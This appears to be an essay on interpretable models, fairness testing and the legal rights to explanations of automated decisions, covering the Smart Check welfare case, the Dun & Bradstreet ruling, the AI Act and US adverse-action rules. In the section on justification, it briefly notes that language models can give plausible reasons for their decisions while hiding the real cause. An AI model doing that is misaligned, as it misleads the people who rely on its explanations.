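Haufe and colleagues object that people can misread simple models much as they misread post-hoc attributions. For example, the employer who corrected an unfair test gave group membership, which was only a suppressor variable, as much weight as the test score. They argue that the usual reading of linear and additive models assumes that features are unrelated. They accept that a model with few features leaves fewer to investigate.

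Rudin distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works. A readable model provides the first kind of explanation. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) recommends studying causes with methods that don't depend on interpreting any single model. Caruana and colleagues likewise state that their model is not causal and leave experts to infer the reasons behind its curves.

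This answer is sound, but it means that a readable model can only partly help someone looking for bias. The asthma term correctly showed what the model would do with an asthmatic patient, but only knowledge of hospital practice explained why. Similarly, a regulator who read the employer's formula would still need to know how the test treated each group.

### The cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, particularly when the data are tables of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and reading the models helped researchers correct the data. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition asking entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team won a prize with an additive model instead, and Rudin reports that interpretable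 models performed as well as the black boxes.

Caruana and colleagues' results also support the claim. The table gives each model's AUC.

| Model | Readable | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
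| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

Newer comparisons show that how much performance is lost by using a readable model depends on the data and the kind of model. *XNNTab* (2025) tested models on seven tabular datasets using the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. Logistic regression came within 0.04 of XGBoost, a widely used black box built from decision trees, on three datasets, but fell more than 0.4 behind on three others. A neural network designed to be readable stayed within about 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven.

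*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compared additive models with XGBoost on 24 datasets. The paper's method, which lets a feature's effect depend on other features, closed a median of 31% of the gap between plain additive models and XGBoost in classification and 37% in predicting quantities, so most of the gap typically remained. In *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025), by contrast, a network with a readable curve for each feature performed about as well as its black-box counterpart.

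*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains part of the variation. Additive models lose accuracy when outcomes depend on combinations of many features, but they remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

It can also be hard to know which readable model to try. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Additive models built from boosted trees usually did best at predicting quantities, along with a method that searches for short formulas, but no method led consistently in classification. Methods that aim for very short models also took much longer to train.

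### Many models that fit equally well

Simple models can often perform about as well as complicated ones because real outcomes are noisy. Suppose that 82% of borrowers with long employment repay, and 78% of those without. A complicated model might learn both figures, while a simple one leaves out employment and predicts an 80% chance of repayment for everyone. If the lender approves anyone above 70%, both models lead to the same approvals and the same mistakes. A sample of a few hundred borrowers might not show which group repays more often.

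The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many equally good models, after a film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same events. Rudin argues that noise produces this effect in steps, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) sets out the same steps. Noise makes complicated models do worse on new cases, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler ones. A larger share of these simpler models then performs about equally well, and some probably have close approximations that are even simpler.

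The argument implies that an accurate simple model probably exists, but someone still has to find it. Finding one also does not reveal the true pattern in the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) points out that explaining one good model gives only one of many accounts that fit the data, and this applies to readable models too.

Images and text are different because their labels contain much less noise. Whether a photograph contains a chair doesn't depend on chance, so a more complicated model can keep improving. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate both fields. Some image networks are partly readable. One identifies a sparrow by comparing its head and throat with typical examples from the training photographs, and Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. A person can see which parts the network matched,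 but another neural computation measures how similar those parts are to the examples.

Babic and colleagues say simple models for text and images are difficult to build, and one as accurate as a complex model may not exist. An employer could use a language model to extract each candidate's years of experience, then apply a readable formula to that number, but the extraction would remain opaque.

When an interpretable model is less accurate, people disagree about what to do. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions, but only when an interpretable model performs equally well.

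### Readable models can still be unfair

Rudin's three-rule model predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, but not for a woman of the same age with a short criminal record. Anyone who reads the rules can see this and object. Proxies are harder to spot, because a reader can't tell from a formula how its features are distributed between groups.

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) measured models' disparate impact using 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. Although the models excluded sensitive attributes, logistic regression had a disparate-impact ratio of 0.67, which means that a marginalised group's rate of favourable decisions was 67% of the comparison group's. The neural network's ratio was 0.58. Both would break US employment regulators' 80% rule.

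The simpler model was therefore less unequal here, but also less accurate, with an AUC of 0.734 against 0.792. This doesn't refute Rudin, who considers linear models too simple for many tasks.

A change to the training data reduced the disparity more than the choice of a simple model did. Reweighing makes some past cases count for more than others, so that group and outcome appear unrelated. In its standard form, each case gets the weight

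(share in the group × share with the outcome) / share with both

If 20% of past applicants belong to a group and 15% of all applicants defaulted, we would expect 3% of applicants to be in both categories by chance. If the real figure is 5%, reweighing counts each of those cases as 0.6 of a case. Alcarva found that reweighing raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by only 0.011.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

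Amsterdam tried a similar correction on Smart Check, a readable model that selected real people's welfare applications for investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) presents the system as an attempt to end a decade of discriminatory algorithms. The news organisation Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and documentation, and had the city run tests on records the city couldn't legally share.

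Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model that learns its curves from small decision trees. It used 15 features, none of which was gender or ethnic background, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city trained it on past investigations, although it admitted that labelling a case "investigation worthy" was partly subjective.

The city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and investigators checked the results without consequences for the applicants.

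| Result for the first model | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the last measure, the model treated Dutch citizens worse. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. Reweighting the training data by nationality removed most of the difference between Western and non-Western applicants, but widened a gap that already disadvantaged full-time parents.

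Before the pilot, the City of Amsterdam stated in a public register that the model chose cases better than staff did and treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. The pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered all incoming applications. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. The city had wanted fewer investigations with a higher success rate, but the number of investigations mostly rose and the success rate barely changed. In late November, the city announced it would shelve the project.

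Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was probably too low, because investigators had found a problem in more than half of the training cases, while staff normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of investigations, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The new bias resembled that of the caseworkers, who had also wrongly investigated women more often than men, and Dutch applicants apparently more often than others. The model's curves could show why it had flagged a particular person, but the city discovered the new bias only by investigating the people the model flagged.

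## What explanation does the law require, and can these methods supply it?

When an automated system in the European Union refuses someone a loan, up to three laws may entitle that person to an explanation: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the consumer credit directive and the AI Act. In the United States, rejected loan applicants have had a right to specific reasons since the 1970s. Each of these rights applies to a single decision about one person. Other rules, such as New York City's on hiring tools, require companies to compare how a system treats different groups.

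### The GDPR and a €10 phone contract

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

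Lawyers disagreed about what this wording covered. Many lenders buy scores from credit agencies, so a lender could argue that its own staff had made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in 2023 in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The meaning of "logic" was also in dispute. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) recounts that an Amsterdam appeal court required companies to disclose only the weights of the factors across all cases. An adviser to the Court of Justice in the SCHUFA case wanted companies to give the reasons for the individual result too.

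The leading case is now the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court hearing the dispute, the information the agency sent her also showed a very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

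The Vienna court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the disclosed information.

The Court of Justice instead held that people have a right to an explanation, in concise and plain language, of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this. But a company can't use a system's complexity as a reason not to explain it. The word "actually" implies that an explanation must be faithful as well as easy to understand. If the agency's real assessment differed from the one it had described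 to CK, it had to explain the difference.

The Court added that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, though the Court didn't specify how many changes a company must report.

A company can't refuse to explain a decision just by claiming a trade secret. If it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person asking may see. The Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow an Austrian provision that normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

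### The consumer credit directive and the AI Act

Since 20 November 2026, EU countries have had to apply the consumer credit directive, 2023/2225. Its right to an explanation has a lower threshold than the GDPR's, because it applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. Applicants can ask for a "clear and comprehensible explanation" that covers the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. They can also give their point of view and ask for a review.

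Górski points out that "logic" is still vague. It could mean the type of algorithm, the data it uses, its general rules or the reasons for one result. The directive's wording resembles the GDPR's, so courts will probably use the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling to interpret it.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on the output of systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including many used in credit scoring and recruitment. People who believe such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to recital 171 (reproduced by Springlex), the explanation should give them a basis for exercising their rights.

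The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so Górski concludes that the consumer credit directive covers credit scoring instead. The article may matter more to rejected job applicants.

It isn't clear whether people can use Article 86 of the EU's AI Act yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses such as employment and access to essential services. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed rules include the one that classifies these systems as high-risk, so an employer could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to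 until December 2027. A rejected applicant could reply that the article refers directly to the Act's list of uses, which lawmakers didn't postpone.

The Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

### Specific reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no exception for complicated models. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau made this explicit in Circular 2022-03, stating that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. The Bureau added in Circular 2023-03 that lenders may not simply choose the nearest reason on the sample form. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to give a more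 specific reason than "purchasing history".

The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, but the law they interpreted remains in force. Lenders must still give the principal reasons for a refusal, and the official commentary on Regulation B forbids them to leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

The commentary also suggests two ways to choose the reasons. A lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. It may use another method if the results are substantially similar. Each approach sets a baseline, which the mathematics of SHAP does not specify.

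### Three notices for one refused loan

In the earlier example of the invented lender, the applicant has a steady income, long employment and a postcode the lender doesn't favour, and scores 60 but needs 70. The SHAP values depend on the baseline the applicant is compared with.

| Applicant compared with | Income | Employment | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with none of the three advantages, who scores 20 | +30 | +10 | 0 |
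| All eight kinds of applicant, who average 45 | +17.5 | +5 | −7.5 |
| Someone who just passes with 70, thanks to income and postcode | 0 | +10 | −20 |

The first comparison gives no reason for the refusal. In the other two, postcode is the only factor that counted against the applicant, so a US lender that followed either method in the commentary would name the postcode.

The same refusal could lead to three different notices, depending on the method.

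| Method | Possible notice | What it could support | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, with a suitable baseline | "Main reason: your postcode." | The US duty to give specific reasons | How the lender combines postcode and income |
| Counterfactual | "With a favoured postcode, you would have got the loan." | The kind of account the Court of Justice suggested | How the lender scored income and employment |
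| Interpretable model | "You scored 60 and needed 70. A favoured postcode adds 20 points if you have a steady income." | Both of these duties, and a description of the procedure under EU law | Why the lender favours some postcodes |

The counterfactual would also identify the right principal reason here, but for other applicants SHAP and counterfactuals could produce different notices. Suppose an applicant with none of the three advantages is compared with someone who has all of them. SHAP attributes 40 of the missing points to income and 10 each to employment and postcode. A US notice might therefore include "length of employment", which did lower the score. But longer employment would never change the decision. The applicant would need a steady income and a favoured postcode to get the loan, so the smallest counterfactual would leave employment out.

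An interpretable model is the safest basis for all these notices, because the lender can derive each one from the formula and check that it is true. Someone still has to put the formula into plain language, and a large additive model would need a summary that might omit something important.

### A scorecard for the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul tried to rank explanation methods by how well they could support the Act's duties. They read Article 86 as requiring explanations that include all and only the features that influenced the output, change little when the case changes slightly, and mention few features. They also gave half weight to whether someone could manipulate the explanation.

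They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property, based on published research. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, all of which the researchers later changed. A method's overall score is the average of its scores for faithfulness, robustness and simplicity, where

robustness = (stability + 0.5 × resistance to manipulation) / 1.5

with each rating divided by 5. The table shows how four methods score under this formula. Anchors searches for a short if-then rule that is nearly always enough to produce the model's decision, and DiCE searches for several different counterfactuals.

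| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Sovrano and colleagues present the scores as a guide to promising methods, not as proof of compliance. Even for that purpose, SHAP's score seems too high. SHAP gets full marks for faithfulness, yet with an unsuitable baseline it gives the refused applicant's postcode a value of zero. DiCE gets the lowest mark for stability because repeated runs return different counterfactuals, but different counterfactuals can all be true. If DiCE had 4 out of 5 for stability instead of 1, it would tie with SHAP.

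The researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the ranking didn't change. They didn't test how errors in the ratings of the methods would affect it. They also left out interpretable models that make the decisions directly, so the ranking doesn't cover the option of a lender replacing its model with an interpretable one.

### Does a refused applicant need an explanation or a justification?

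None of the three notices gives a good reason for favouring some postcodes. Górski thinks this is the main failing of technical explanations. An explanation describes how a system reached a result, while a justification shows why the result is acceptable under the law, the contract and the facts of the case. Górski argues that credit applicants need a justification, and calls technical explanations on their own a "regulatory fiction" because lenders can comply formally without helping anyone.

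Górski compares lenders with judges, who are expected to give reasons based on law and evidence, not to describe which neurons fired. A judge who relies on an expert can't simply report that the expert decided the case, and a bank that relies on a credit agency's score shouldn't be able to simply report that the score decided the application. Górski also cites experiments in which lawyers didn't know how to interpret the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP.

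This view has some legal support. European data protection guidelines recommend telling people which categories of data a company uses and why it considers them pertinent. The consumer credit directive also limits lenders' assessments to relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances", which must be necessary and proportionate. The invented lender would have to show that a postcode qualifies. Evidence that people in the favoured area repay more often would help, but the applicant could answer that it describes their neighbours' finances rather than their own.

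A lender could write a persuasive justification that has nothing to do with how its model works. Babic and Cohen see this danger in reasons given after a decision, and the Court of Justice's demand for the principles "actually applied" guards against it. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, with a layer of logical rules to keep the drafts accurate. But language models can give plausible reasons for their own decisions while leaving out the real cause. A lender therefore needs a faithful explanation before it can honestly justify a decision.

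Górski's claim that justification is "the only path to genuine transparency" also seems too strong. One of Górski's own examples is a notice that an applicant would have got the loan if they had been 50 or younger. This explanation is purely technical, but it would immediately help someone who suspected age discrimination.

*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) proposes a format closer to legal reasoning, in which a system presents arguments that other arguments can defeat. One way to represent a past case is as two rules, one favouring each side, and a third that determines which prevails. For the refused loan, a steady income would be an argument for approval, the unfavoured postcode an argument against, and the applicant could challenge the rule that lets the postcode prevail. But a model trained on loan records doesn't contain arguments like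 these. Someone would have to write them and show that they match what the model does.

### Finding grounds to contest a decision

The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who can't find anything wrong with it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, conclude that a single counterfactual rarely provides information that a person could use to demand that a decision be revoked or at least reviewed.

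Counterfactual explanations may not reveal discrimination, partly because people usually want them in order to get a better decision next time. That calls for features a person can change, such as savings, while evidence of discrimination usually involves features they can't easily change, such as race, sex or age. A rejected candidate might learn truthfully that one more year of experience would have been enough, and never learn that being white would also have been enough. The company chooses which counterfactual to disclose, and it has little reason to choose one that could lead to a lawsuit.

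Checking each protected attribute separately may not be enough. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still reject a candidate if only their race or only their sex were different, but would accept them if both were. With k attributes that each have one alternative value, the number of combinations to test is

2ᵏ − 1

which is 7 for three attributes and 1,023 for ten.

Even the right counterfactual may need supporting evidence. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whose case involved personality tests that employers used to reject applicants for low-skilled service jobs. It would have helped Behm to know that a better test result would have led to an interview. But he would also have had to show that his result reflected his bipolar disorder, and that the disorder didn't affect his ability to do the work.

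Models can also be wrong about unusual people. In an invented example, a health model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that his risk would be lower if he weren't vegan. This makes sense for most people because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that often causes excess iron. The counterfactual gives him grounds to object, but only if he knows enough medicine to see why the usual reasoning doesn't fit him.

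Errors in the data are a third problem. If a bank has recorded the wrong debts for a mortgage applicant, a counterfactual about the debt-to-income ratio might reveal the mistake, but one about savings would not. Huang and Grote point out that showing applicants their records would be a much easier way to find such errors. The GDPR already gives people the right to see their data. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court of Justice distinguished the right to check one's data from the right to an explanation of how the company used it, so an applicant in the EU should ask for both.

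Huang and Grote propose letting people query the model a limited number of times with changes they choose, helped by a case worker who knows the law and the model. Behm could then have asked about his personality test directly. The limit is necessary because unlimited queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. Case workers would be expensive, and people who learn how a model works could manipulate their applications.

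Because of these difficulties, some critics would rather have independent institutions establish that a model is safe, as regulators do for medicines, than equip every applicant to investigate it. Huang and Grote reply that this would take away people's ability to challenge decisions about them. The two approaches are compatible and find different faults. Yaojun can't measure how the model treats vegans in general, but can report a blood disorder that an institution with thousands of records wouldn't easily know about.

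### Duties to test for group bias

Even a complete and faithful explanation of one refusal can't show that members of one ethnic group are less likely to live in the postcodes the model favours, so laws that address group bias require different evidence.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor divides the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. This calculation doesn't use SHAP values or counterfactuals. US employment regulators apply their 80% rule to the same ratio, but the city's law sets no minimum and doesn't entitle rejected candidates to the reasons for their rejection.

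The first version of Colorado's AI law, passed in 2024, combined both types of duty. It required companies that used AI for decisions such as lending and hiring to assess the risk of discrimination. They also had to give refused applicants the principal reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human. The state delayed the law in 2025 and re-enacted it in 2026.

EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity, which makes it harder for companies to test for group bias. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act added an exception, Article 4a (text on EUR-Lex), that allows companies to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

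Developers of high-risk systems will have to check their data for bias once the postponed rules take effect. Organisations that only use these systems may test for bias under Article 4a, but the article "does not create any obligation" to do so. For example, a bank that buys a scoring model may use ethnicity data to check whether the model's postcode rule disadvantages one group.
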